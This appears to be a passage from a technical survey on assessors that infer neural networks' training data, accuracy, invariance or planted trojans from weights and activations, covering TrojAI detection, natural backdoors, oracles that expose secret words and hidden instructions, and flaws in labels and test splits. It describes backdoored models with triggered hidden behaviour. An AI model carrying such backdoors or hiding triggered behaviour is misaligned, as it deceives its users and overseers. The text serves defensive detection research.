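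The main test population, Model Jungle, has 14,000 models, including 4,000 image classifiers from four trees. Each classifier was fully fine-tuned on 50 classes chosen at random from 100. The assessor predicts whether a classifier was trained on each of the 100 classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On classifiers held out from its training, ProbeX averaged 79.9%, compared with 66.4% for the linear assessor that takes every weight in a layer as input.

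### What a single response misses

Different weights can produce the same XU. For the artificial input (1, 1), a unit with the weights (1, 2) gives the response 1 + 2 = 3. A unit with the weights (2, 1) also gives 3, so the encoder can't distinguish the two.

*What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) adds three more responses, each with its own learned matrix: XᵀV, XXᵀW and XᵀXZ. XᵀV passes artificial signals through the layer backwards. The last two also depend on how similar the layer's rows or columns are to each other. With the same artificial input, XᵀXZ gives (3, 6) for the first unit and (6, 3) for the other, which separates them. The method, called multi-view probing, rescales each response before combining them because the last two would otherwise tend to be much larger.

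On the ResNet classifiers, most of the gain over ProbeX came without the extra responses. Heo and colleagues' encoder reached 90.4% with XU alone, compared with 81.6% for ProbeX and 92.2% for the full method. On the three vision transformers, the extra responses account for most of the improvement.

### Subtracting the base model

Multi-view probing still takes the fine-tuned weights as input, and most of their content comes from the base model. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) subtract the base weights first, which they call displacement probing. Huster and colleagues did the same subtraction in trojan detection. For the responses that use XXᵀ and XᵀX, Shin, Lee and colleagues subtract the same product computed from the base weights. In a refined version, they learn the reference to subtract, starting from the average of the tree's training models.

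The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Shin and colleagues measured on held-out Model Jungle classifiers. MAE and DINO are vision transformers originally trained without labels. The ProbeX version here has about as many parameters as the methods below it.

| Method | ResNet-101 | Supervised vision transformer | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven statistics per group of weights | 65.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
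| ProbeX, enlarged | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| Multi-view probing | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Displacement from the base model | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| Displacement from a learned reference | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

The first row uses the summary that Unterthiner and colleagues found very effective for predicting accuracy. On the three transformers, it is barely better than guessing. Each class makes up only 2% of a classifier's fine-tuning data, so it has a tiny effect on a layer's overall statistics.

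Subtracting the base weights helped on three of the four trees. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size made little difference, so the choice of reference matters. This is slightly puzzling, because subtraction shifts all models equally, which an adjustable offset to the responses could also do. When Shin and colleagues added such an offset, starting from zero, accuracy on ResNet stayed at 91.1%. Subtraction therefore probably makes existing information easier to learn from rather than adding any.

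The user doesn't need the original base model, because starting from the average of the fine-tuned models worked about as well, provided they all came from the same tree. When 5% of the averaged models came from other trees, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points.

### New classes, but not new base models

The other 10,000 models in Model Jungle are adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Horwitz and colleagues trained each adapter on five to ten pictures of one class, such as a breed of dog. Here the assessor learns to map an adapter's weights to a list of numbers representing the name of the class. For a class absent from its training data, it picks the name whose list is closest to its output.

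This allows a harder test that holds out classes as well as adapters. Heo and colleagues held out 150 classes from the set with 1,000 classes, which has only five adapters per class. Choosing among these 150, multi-view probing picked the right class for 98.0% of the adapters, and ProbeX for 52.4%. On new adapters for familiar classes, their accuracy was 97.9% and 35.8%. ProbeX probably does better on the unfamiliar classes because it has fewer names to choose from. In the smaller set, with 200 classes and 25 adapters per class, both methods scored above 94% on both tests.

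None of these tests held out a base model. Horwitz and colleagues name this as the main limitation of ProbeX, which needs a new assessor for each new tree. Training one takes under ten minutes, but someone must first collect labelled models from that tree. Shin and colleagues tested displacement probing only on image models. They expect it to be most useful for language models, but leave those to future work.

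### Reading a language model's adapter

Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B on the same set of school science questions, varying settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, and measured each adapter's accuracy. They then trained an assessor on 80% of the adapters and used it to predict the accuracy of a held-out 10% from their weights. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured accuracies and were off by 0.3 percentage points on average. A simple neural network that took the adapter's two weight matrices, B and A, as one long list of numbers reached a correlation of 0.72.

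The near-perfect correlation is less impressive than it looks. The published errors imply that the accuracies had a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, yet the simple network was off by only 1.3 points on average, so probably most of the adapters were about equally accurate and a few were much worse. The comparison also included only methods that used weights, with no baseline that predicted accuracy from the training settings alone. Such a baseline did well for small networks, and it could do well here too, because a high learning rate also leaves larger changes in the weights.

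The adapter's training data was much harder to recover. Han and colleagues trained 20,000 adapters on one short text each and tried to predict which of 28 emotion labels the text had. Their AUC was 0.61, while the other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Prediction worked better for Stable Diffusion adapters trained on 21 photographs of one person, with an AUC of 0.90 across 40 features such as grey hair. An assessor trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 did almost as well on adapters for version 1.5, so an assessor can work on adapters for a closely related base model.

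Han and colleagues also used the accuracy assessor to search for similar adapters on four tasks it had not been trained on. They took an adapter trained on a few examples of one task and searched for the most similar one among 1,296 adapters, split about evenly across the four tasks. The closest match came from the same task 38% of the time when the query adapter was trained on one example, and 71% of the time when it was trained on 256. A random pick would be right about 25% of the time.

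The most obvious use for such assessors is screening uploads to a public repository. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) considers adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. A safety team can't create such adapters as training examples, so the paper proposes training the detector on harmless stand-ins, such as adapters trained on ordinary faces grouped by apparent age. This supplies labelled examples, but good results on harmless adapters can't show how many harmful ones the detector would catch.

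### Training a model to describe its own changes

The assessors above choose from a fixed list of answers or predict a number. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train one that answers in words. The builder fine-tunes a base model into many versions Mᵢ, each with a known answer yᵢ to a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?". The builder then trains a single extra adapter, A, to minimise

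(1/n) Σᵢ L(answer of Mᵢ with A added to question q; yᵢ)

where L is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the right words. The fine-tuned models stay fixed, and only A changes. To assess a new version, the user adds A to it and asks the question. There is no separate summary, because the assessed model itself produces the answer.

In the main test, each version had a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it mentioned only if the user's message began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others with different topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When another model guessed the topic from each version's replies to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses averaged 1.38. The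 adapter still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code.

The adapter performed very well on topics absent from its training data. However, every version in the test had a hidden topic, so the scores don't show what the adapter would output for a model without one.

Adapters trained on one kind of change also failed to transfer to another. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on 8,760 model versions that had learned invented news stories, and asked it for the headline behind each set of stories. On Qwen3-4B, this adapter scored 4.22 on held-out stories but 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news stories. Goel and colleagues attribute this to small, uniform training sets and expect larger, more varied ones to help.

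Finding the trigger was harder still. They trained another adapter to report the three-digit code, and it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five base models. They suggest that to name a topic, the model only has to activate part of the hidden behaviour, while to name the code, it has to work backwards from a mechanism that recognises the code. They say this explanation is partly speculation.

### Training a model to read activations

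A related approach does not need a population of models. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions in ordinary language about a language model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer a wide range of these questions.

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads. The user runs the original model on some text and saves the activations from one layer. The question to the oracle includes a placeholder for each saved activation v. Early in the oracle's own processing, the method changes the activation h at that placeholder to

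h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

so that the added part always has the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the method adds (6, 8).

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the saved activations. All the training activations came from the original model. The researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned versions that were not used in training, with questions about things those versions had learned.

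In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each hinted at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, versions of Llama-3.3-70B followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified these in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. Methods that use only a model's answers are harder to beat, but the oracles matched or beat the best of them on two of the three tests with secrets.

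The oracles could also describe what fine-tuning had changed. Karvonen and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmless text and gave the oracles the difference between the two models' activations. The oracles' answers could show, for instance, that a fine-tuned model had learned to give risky financial advice.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that alone, so a good answer doesn't prove that it has extracted anything beyond the text. The secret-word test is less open to this objection because the word doesn't appear in the text. The paper also finds faults in the training data and tasks that researchers normally use.

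An oracle learns from many activations of one model rather than from many models labelled as having or lacking a property, so it is not quite an assessor in the sense used here. Needing only one model makes it practical for large models, but a user can judge the whole model from its answers about a few activations only if they pick the right text and the right question.

### Why input probes can't find an unknown trojan

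Input probes have the same limitation, but more severely. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on 40 language models trained for the TrojAI round of April 2024. For each trojan, the researchers ran inputs with and without the trigger through the model and saved the last activation after every layer. They subtracted the average activation for ordinary inputs from the average for inputs that set off the trojan to get a direction d. The probe scores a new input with activation z as d · z.

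On held-out inputs, the probe from the best layer had a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly high because the researchers picked the best layer on the same inputs. To check that the probes were not just detecting the trigger's last word, they repeated the experiment with that word added to the ordinary inputs, and got the same mean and median. Most probes reached full accuracy by about the fourth layer. The AUC averaged 0.998 for trojans whose planted response came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 for those whose response could come anywhere later in the text.

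The probes detected triggered behaviour this well only because the researchers already had the trigger. They tested each probe on held-out inputs, but had built it from examples of the same trojan. Someone inspecting an unknown model has no such examples, so they can't compute d. If they knew the trigger, they could search the text for it, since the triggers in this round were fixed phrases. Deciding whether an unknown model has a trojan still requires a detector that classifies whole models. The best four entries in the same round did this perfectly on the official test models, but not on models with weaker trojans.

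## Where the labels come from and when the test is circular

An assessor's accuracy is the share of labels it reproduces, so a high score is only as meaningful as the labels. In this literature, labels come from measurement, construction or human judgement.

A measured label is the result of a test on the network. Unterthiner and colleagues labelled each network with its accuracy on unseen images, then predicted that accuracy from the weights. Correct predictions show that the weights contain enough information to forecast the test result, but they don't show how the network behaves in cases the test doesn't cover, such as a user's own photographs. The label also has a small sampling error. On 10,000 test images, a network with a true accuracy of 50% will typically score within about half a percentage point of it.

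A constructed label records what the builder did to a network, such as planting a trojan. A correct prediction shows that the assessor can tell which group the network came from, but the groups may differ in unintended ways, as Suri and Evans found. A planted trojan also may not work, so the TrojAI organisers measured how often the triggers succeeded. According to Reese and colleagues, a trojaned model qualified for the language-model round of April 2024 only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time.

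A judged label is an expert's opinion, so a correct prediction shows that the assessor can match the expert's judgment. It shows something about the network only if the expert was right. The main example is the invariance assessor, whose test is partly circular because the experts looked at the same variance matrices that the assessor uses.

### How the experts decided

Three professionals, each with at least seven years' experience, labelled the 600 networks. They had the variance matrices, the training settings, and curves showing how the error changed during training. Under the guideline that Liao and colleagues describe, a network generally counted as invariant if it met four conditions:

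1. Its training images covered at least the whole range under test, which for rotation means −15° to 15°.
2. The training curves showed no obvious underfitting or overfitting.
3. The matrices looked normal, with no large values and no crossed or jagged patterns.
4. Nothing in its training cast doubt on its invariance, such as random labels on half the images.

Only the condition about the matrices concerns how the network responds to rotated pictures. The condition about training images rules out any network that is invariant for a reason other than its training images, such as its design. Such networks could well exist. Liao reports that, in the later study of backgrounds, one expert said vision transformers seemed naturally more robust to background changes.

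Comparing the twelve networks with nearly equal robust accuracy suggests how far the training records determine the experts' verdict. The rule "invariant if the training rotations covered ±15°" matches the experts' label for ten of them, and the best cut-off on robust accuracy matches it for nine. The rule fails on network 1, which has extreme activations, and on network 12, which trained for only three epochs. Rejecting every network with a known fault would correct network 1 but get network 35 wrong. The experts passed network 35 despite its reduced training set, which the guideline lists as a fault, so they evidently used some discretion.

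An assessor that predicts these labels may be detecting invariance or the traces that rotated training images leave in the matrices. The two usually occur together, because training on rotated images is a standard way to make a network invariant. A tester most needs to catch the exceptions, networks that are still sensitive to rotation after training on rotated images.

Suppose, for illustration, that the experts label 80% of networks correctly and the assessor matches their label for 91%. The assessor's accuracy is then between 71% and 89%. It is 89% if every disagreement with the experts corrects one of their mistakes, and 71% if the assessor repeats all their mistakes and adds its own. Because the experts and the assessor rely on the same matrices, a misleading matrix will tend to mislead both, which pushes the assessor's accuracy towards 71%.

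### What agreement between the experts shows

Liao and colleagues checked their labels by measuring how well the experts agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of networks on which two experts agree, and pₑ is the share expected if they labelled at random in the same proportions. If both call half the networks invariant, pₑ is 0.5. Agreement on 90% of networks then gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

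The three pairs of experts had kappas of 0.818, 0.801 and 0.763. The final labels are split almost evenly, with 286 networks invariant and 314 variant, so these kappas mean that each pair agreed on roughly 88% to 91% of them. For about 15% of the networks, the label was decided by a two-to-one vote.

Each expert agreed better with the majority vote (kappas of 0.927, 0.890 and 0.871). These figures are inflated because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. If three people labelled every network by tossing a coin, any two of them would agree half the time, for a kappa of zero. But each would match the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5, because a person is outvoted only when both others disagree with them.

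The higher figures in fact follow almost entirely from the lower ones. With three experts and two labels, an expert disagrees with the majority only when alone in dissent. If D₁₂ is the rate at which experts 1 and 2 disagree, and likewise for the other pairs, then expert 1 is alone at a rate of

(D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃) / 2

Because the labels are so evenly split, 1 − κ can replace each D. This gives (0.182 + 0.199 − 0.237)/2 = 0.072, which means a kappa of 0.928; the published value is 0.927. The same calculation gives 0.890 and 0.873 for the other two experts. Agreement with the majority therefore adds practically no evidence that the labels are reliable.

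The random forest matched the experts' vote for 88% to 95% of networks, about as often as two experts agreed with each other. This makes it a plausible substitute for an expert, though it would be fairer to compare it with a fourth expert whose vote didn't count towards the label.

Even genuine agreement shows only that the experts were consistent. They shared a guideline and the same records, and it takes no judgement to read in a record that a network was trained on rotations of up to 10°. Experts can also agree closely when the test is poor. In the background study, agreement among the experts, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was highest (0.906) with the most similar backgrounds, which test very little, and fell to 0.384 with random backgrounds.

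### The authors' defence of the labels

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not ground truth, and say that none exists because there is no standard definition of levels of invariance. They therefore asked three experts and used the majority vote as a "pseudo ground truth", citing earlier work in which majority votes were better than individual annotations. The test is still circular, because a vote can't correct a mistake that all three experts make for the same reason. A tester can also measure a particular consequence of invariance, such as how often a network fails on tilted photographs, without an agreed general scale.

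They also withheld the training records from the assessor, so it can't look up the range of rotations and repeat the experts' reasoning. But the labels still reflect those records, because the experts had them. Recovering such labels from the matrices alone shows that the matrices contain evidence of how a network was trained, but it doesn't test invariance.

The forest also did about as well when the training networks and the test networks had different test images. This is evidence that the assessor does not depend on particular images. The labels stayed the same, however, so the check does not test whether they are right.

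### Tests that would break the circle

Blind annotation, in which the experts see neither the matrices nor the training records, is one way to avoid this circularity. The annotation in Liao's thesis was partly blind, since the two professionals judged the networks from the sparse-classifier matrices without the training records. Their agreement (a kappa of about 0.7) was lower than in the main study. Access to the records may have helped the experts in the main study agree, but the matrices and the number of experts also differed.

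The same two professionals hardly agreed when they saw only a few random examples of each network's behaviour. A fully blind study would therefore have to show them many more examples, chosen in the same way for every network. The resulting labels would still be opinions, but the assessor could no longer succeed just by relying on the same source of information as the experts.

Comparing the labels with a measured outcome would be more convincing. The background study makes one such comparison, between the experts' labels and worst-case accuracy, calculated from the networks' answers. The kappa was only 0.387. Liao and colleagues take this to mean that the labels are consistent with the traditional measure but also reflect other factors. That may be true, but the experts may also have reacted to patterns that make no difference when the networks are used. Deciding between these explanations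 requires an outcome that depends on neither the matrices nor the existing test images.

Newly photographed objects would provide one. A tester could photograph objects from the ten CIFAR10 classes with the camera level and then tilted to several angles up to 15°. Tilting the camera also avoids the cropped or filled corners that software rotation produces. For each network, the tester would count the objects it recognises upright and record the share that it gets wrong at one or more of the other angles. This share is the new label, and the tester would compare how well four predictors forecast it:

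- the finished assessor, with no further training
- robust accuracy on the old test images
- robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy
- the range of rotations in the network's training images

If the assessor predicted the failures better than the other three, it would mean the matrices contain information about behaviour that simpler measures lack. If the range of training rotations predicted them just as well, the assessor would probably have learned to recognise how networks were trained. The sample should include networks whose behaviour is likely to differ from what their training would suggest, such as those that still respond strongly to rotation after training on rotated images.

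The test would need many photographs. If a network fails on a quarter of the objects, a sample of 200 objects gives a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to separate networks as similar as the twelve above. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,900 objects, or somewhat fewer when comparing networks tested on the same objects. But the tester could use the same photographs for all 450 CIFAR10 networks.

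If the assessor failed this test, it could still save experts from inspecting thousands of matrices. It just wouldn't be a test of invariance.

### Natural trojans in clean networks

Constructed labels avoid this circularity, because the builder decides which networks get a trojan before anyone computes a summary. The label "clean" is still a problem, because a network that nobody has tampered with can contain a natural trojan, also called a natural backdoor. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" in their main analysis, because "trojan" implies intent.

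They give the example of a network that classifies buildings in aerial pictures. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the network may learn to associate pitches with schools. An army could then disguise a base by building a pitch there.

Such weaknesses may be common. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) cites an earlier finding of natural trojans in a network trained on untampered CIFAR-10 images. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones, and that these caused many false alarms.

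Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that detectors misjudged. They took each team's best entry and counted the clean test models that at least half the teams classified as trojaned. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In the second round, only 2 of the 72 clean models were misclassified this way.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 40% in *EX-RAY*. A model can have a natural backdoor without misleading half the teams, especially when the teams can learn the difference from labelled examples. The two figures also come from different sets of models.

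A misjudged model does not necessarily have a natural trojan, either. In the fifth round, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round. That dataset may produce natural weaknesses, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on it. Misjudged models also tended to have stronger adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. Reese and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that many models with the same traits caused no false alarms.

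Reese and colleagues tested for natural trojans more directly by searching clean and trojaned traffic-sign networks from round 11 for small patches that changed the networks' answers. In the trojaned networks, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Otherwise, clean and trojaned networks responded similarly, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. They conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, that the labels "clean" and "poisoned" are still valid, and that natural weaknesses don't appear to have distorted the programme's scores.

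The experiment supports this conclusion for round 11, but that round had hardly any false alarms to explain, because detectors misjudged only 1 of 108 clean models, the fewest of any round. The conclusion is less secure for round 5, where detectors misjudged 14% of the clean models. The gap between 80% and nearly 100% also exists partly because the organisers made their triggers so reliable. A planted trigger that works 70% of the time would be harder to tell from a natural one.

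Another possible remedy is to measure natural weakness and use the result as a label. Reese and colleagues propose comparing a network's error rates on pictures of one class with and without some incidental feature:

z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of pictures, and p* is the error rate for the two groups combined. They tried this on a network that sorts satellite pictures into about 60 kinds of site. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate on the rest with a z of −14.3. That is far more than chance would explain, even given that they picked the most extreme of many time windows.

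However, z measures how certain a difference is, not how large. With 10,000 pictures in each group, error rates of 30% and 33% give a z of about 4.6 in absolute value, but an attacker could do little with a 3-point difference. Reese and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether networks with high values cause more false alarms.

For language models, they define a natural trojan as harmful behaviour that arises from patterns in untampered training data. Their experiments cover only planted trojans, so they don't show how common natural ones are in these models.

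Whether "clean" is the right label for a network with a natural backdoor depends on what the user wants to know. *EX-RAY* argues that natural backdoors are inevitable and that nobody should blame a model's creators for them. A buyer who suspects sabotage needs to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones, and constructed labels do this. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) finds natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones and says that defences designed for planted ones are largely ineffective against them. A user who only wants a safe model needs labels based on measured vulnerability. An assessor trained on constructed labels could label a vulnerable network clean, and the test would count this as correct.

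### Checking one assessor with another

An assessor is itself a machine-learning model, so it needs testing too. Liao argues throughout the thesis that a single accuracy score can't adequately describe how a model behaves, but evaluates the assessors with one. Liao admits that this is not ideal and leaves better methods to future work.

A second assessor trained to judge the first would also need labels. If the first assessor supplied them, the second would learn to repeat its mistakes. Labels from the experts who labeled the first assessor's training data would lead both assessors to reproduce the experts' mistakes, so they could agree perfectly while being wrong. Any further assessor would have the same problem.

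Only a direct measurement stops this regress. Testing for invariance means showing the network tilted photographs and counting its mistakes. Testing for a trojan means adding the suspected trigger to fresh inputs and checking how the network responds. Measurement still involves some human judgement, because someone has to say that a photograph shows a cat, but that judgement is easy and requires no knowledge of the network.

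Assessors are still useful. A developer with 1,000 similar networks could measure 100 of them, check the assessor against those results, and rely on it for the other 900.

### Selecting or training networks by their score

Liao and colleagues suggest that their framework could prevent unwanted deployment, which would mean using its verdicts to choose networks, but they did not test this. The closest experiment in Liao's thesis merged the features that the sparse classifiers had selected at five angles. The merged classifier was more accurate than one trained on pictures from all five angles. This shows that features selected during an invariance test can help improve a model, but the experiment did not use the assessor's verdict.

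Errors in the score matter more when a developer uses it to choose a network, because the network with the highest score is likely to be one whose score is too high. If the errors and the true values are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of that network's lead over the mean score is error. The developer should therefore measure the chosen network before relying on it.

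Städeli and colleagues did have such a measurement, because they replayed completed training runs and used predicted accuracy to decide which ones to stop. Selecting runs this way worked well, but the predictions did not influence how the networks trained.

Training networks to get a good score would be riskier, because the relationship the assessor learned from ordinary networks might no longer hold, and the score might improve without the property improving. For invariance, a developer could check for this by training one group of networks on the score and another without it, then comparing how often each group fails on new tilted photographs.

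## How an assessor's accuracy is measured

Even with perfect labels, an accuracy figure can be misleading if the builder tested the assessor on too few models, or on near-copies of the models it was trained on.

### Counting models, not images

An assessor gives one verdict per network, so each tested network is one data point, however many images it processes. One of the sets that Liao and colleagues used contains 150 networks. If each network processed the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10 at 31 rotations, the set would produce more than 46 million answers. They would make the variance matrices more precise, but the assessor would still give only 150 verdicts.

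If the networks are independent of each other, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n networks is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If an assessor judges 91% of 150 networks correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 150), or about 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 96%.

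Liao and colleagues report the random forest's accuracy on these networks as 91.31% ± 2.02%. The 2.02 is the spread over ten repeats of cross-validation on the same 150 networks, which is different from a standard error. It shows how much the result depends on how the networks are divided and on the forest's own random choices. More repeats would make the average steadier but wouldn't add any networks. On the digit networks, the spread was 1.02 points, while the standard error is 2.7. The division wasn't fully random, because the same 50 networks always formed one of the three parts.

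Sampling error also affects comparisons between methods. If the forest's errors were independent of robust accuracy's, the standard error of the difference between the two methods would be about 4 points. The forest's 15-point lead on rotation is far too large to be due to chance, but its 4-point lead on the digit networks could easily be due to chance. If both methods tend to fail on the same networks, the standard error is smaller and the 4-point lead is more convincing.

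The AUC has the same limitation, although it compares pairs of models. With 24 trojaned and 24 clean models there are 576 pairs, but still only 48 models. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.07 with that many models. TrojAI's rounds on malicious network traffic had 48 test models each, so the difference between the scores of 0.72 for weight analysis and 0.71 for trigger inversion is well within that error.

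The language-model round of April 2024 had 12 test models. A detector that judges 78% of such models correctly would still get all 12 right about one time in 20.

### Related models on both sides of a split

The standard error formula assumes that the networks are independent, but populations often contain closely related ones, such as checkpoints (snapshots saved during one training run), copies that began from the same starting weights, or networks that differ only in their random seed. If related networks appear in both the training set and the test set, the assessor can score well by recognising which group a network belongs to and repeating that group's label.

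Unterthiner and colleagues point out a possible case in the margin study by Jiang and colleagues, who trained three networks with each combination of settings and didn't keep the three together when splitting. The variance of the generalization gap was around 10⁻⁵ among networks that differed only in seed, compared with 10⁻³ among all networks. Under ten-fold cross-validation, about 99% of test networks would have at least one such sibling in the training set. An assessor that simply predicted the average gap of two siblings would have an R² of

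1 − (1.5 × 10⁻⁵) / 10⁻³ = 0.985

which is higher than any result Jiang and colleagues reported. Their linear regression had only 20 coefficients and a constant, so it couldn't memorise dozens of families. Leakage therefore probably explains only part of its success. Repeating the cross-validation with siblings kept together would show how much.

Related networks also reduce the effective size of the test set. If 150 networks consist of 50 groups of three near-copies, they provide little more information than 50 independent networks, and the standard error of a 91% accuracy rises from 2.3 to about 4 percentage points.

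Dataset builders have tried several ways to keep related networks from being divided between training and test sets. Schürholt and colleagues saved most of their networks at 51 points in training and put all the checkpoints from one run in the same part of the split. In many of their collections, ten networks share each combination of settings, and this rule alone doesn't keep those ten together. Unterthiner and colleagues trained only one network per combination, so they had no such groups to keep together.

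However, according to Schürholt, every network in Unterthiner and colleagues' collection has the same seed, so an assessor of raw weights could use shared initial weights as a shortcut. In Schürholt's own MNIST populations, networks that shared a seed clustered by initialisation method and activation function, and random seeds dispersed these clusters. Unterthiner and colleagues' collection has similar clusters, which may be another reason raw weights predicted accuracy so well there.

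Biologists face the same problem with related molecules. *Refnd* (2026) predicts how well peptides, short chains of amino acids, kill microbes. For test peptides at least 80% identical to one in the training set, a small neural network's predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.73. The correlation fell to 0.50 for test peptides that were at most 50% identical to any training peptide. An assessor's builder could report results the same way, grouping test networks by their distance from the nearest training network.

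### What each split can support

The right way to split a population depends on where someone plans to use the assessor.

| Kept on one side of the split | What a good score supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each saved model | The assessor works on models that may have close relatives in the training set | Jiang and colleagues |
| Each training run, with all its checkpoints | It works on new runs, possibly with familiar settings | Schürholt and colleagues |
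| Each combination of settings | It works on new settings from the same range | Unterthiner and colleagues, within one dataset |
| Each architecture | It works on a new network design for the same task | Xu and colleagues, cat-versus-dog classifiers |
| Each dataset | It works on networks trained on new data | Unterthiner and colleagues, across datasets |

An assessor can pass a test on new datasets when every network has the same architecture and still fail on a new architecture, so splitting by dataset isn't simply a stricter version of splitting by architecture.

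The sample size also depends on the claim. Xu and colleagues tested 32 networks of each of six designs, 192 in all, but for the claim that their detector works on new designs, the sample size is closer to six.

Schürholt's study measured how much the choice of split matters when predicting the generalization gap. Each assessor ranked held-out networks trained on the same dataset as its training networks, and then networks trained on three other datasets. Averaging the published values of Kendall's tau gives:

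| Summary | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Learned embeddings | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Layer-by-layer weight statistics | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Assessors lose most of their ability to rank networks on a new dataset, and embeddings lose their lead. Had the test split networks only within datasets, embeddings would have seemed the better summary, but they are better only when the dataset stays the same.

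### Testing on hidden models

A builder who can see the test models may tune the assessor to them, even unintentionally. To prevent this, the TrojAI programme used sequestered testing, in which the test models stay on a closed system and the detectors run there. As Reese and colleagues describe, each team packed its detector and the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and uploaded it. NIST's system copied the container to a virtual machine with no network connection, ran it on the hidden models, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could first test their containers on a few public models to find software faults.

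The programme did not send the test models to the teams, although that would have been easier, because people could then have examined them by hand and the programme's goal was detectors that work automatically. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge hid the labels of its test networks and enforced its rules through an honour system and checks of the winners' code.

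Even when the test models are hidden, teams can learn from their scores. TrojAI teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and keep changes that raised their scores. Suppose a team submits ten detectors, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test has 100 models. Each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so if the detectors' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. NIST therefore kept a separate holdout set of hidden models to check whether detectors had overfitted the test set.

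Reese and colleagues examined three series of submissions to the image round of February 2021, which had 1,007 public models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. One team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the public models and poorly on the test and holdout models. Its fifth entry did worse on the public models but better on the other two sets. The teams had overfitted to the public models but apparently not to the leaderboard, since no series did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set.

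This is reassuring, but it covers only one round with fairly large test sets. The language-model rounds had no holdout set, so the same check wasn't possible.

### Rankings and probabilities

TrojAI detectors output a probability that a model has a trojan. The programme at first judged them mainly by average cross-entropy, for which lower is better. Huster and colleagues minimised the same measure when fitting their linear classifier. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that, 0.345.

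Cross-entropy rewards calibration as well as accuracy. A detector is calibrated if, among the models it gives an 80% probability of having a trojan, about 80% have one. Users need calibration if they want to act on the probability itself, for instance to decide which models need a resource-intensive inspection.

Three imaginary detectors show the effect. Each is right about 95% of the trojaned models and 95% of the clean ones, but they express different degrees of confidence:

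| Probability given to the chosen answer | Cross-entropy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.9999 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

Only the calibrated detector, in the middle row, meets the target. The cautious detector has a small loss on every model, and the overconfident one has large losses on its few mistakes. A detector that gave a clean model a probability of exactly 1 would have an infinite cross-entropy.

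The early TrojAI detectors were often right but badly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and some kept them away from 0 and 1 to limit the penalty for confident errors. The programme eventually made the AUC its main score because it measures how well a detector separates trojaned models from clean ones, whatever scale the detector's scores use.

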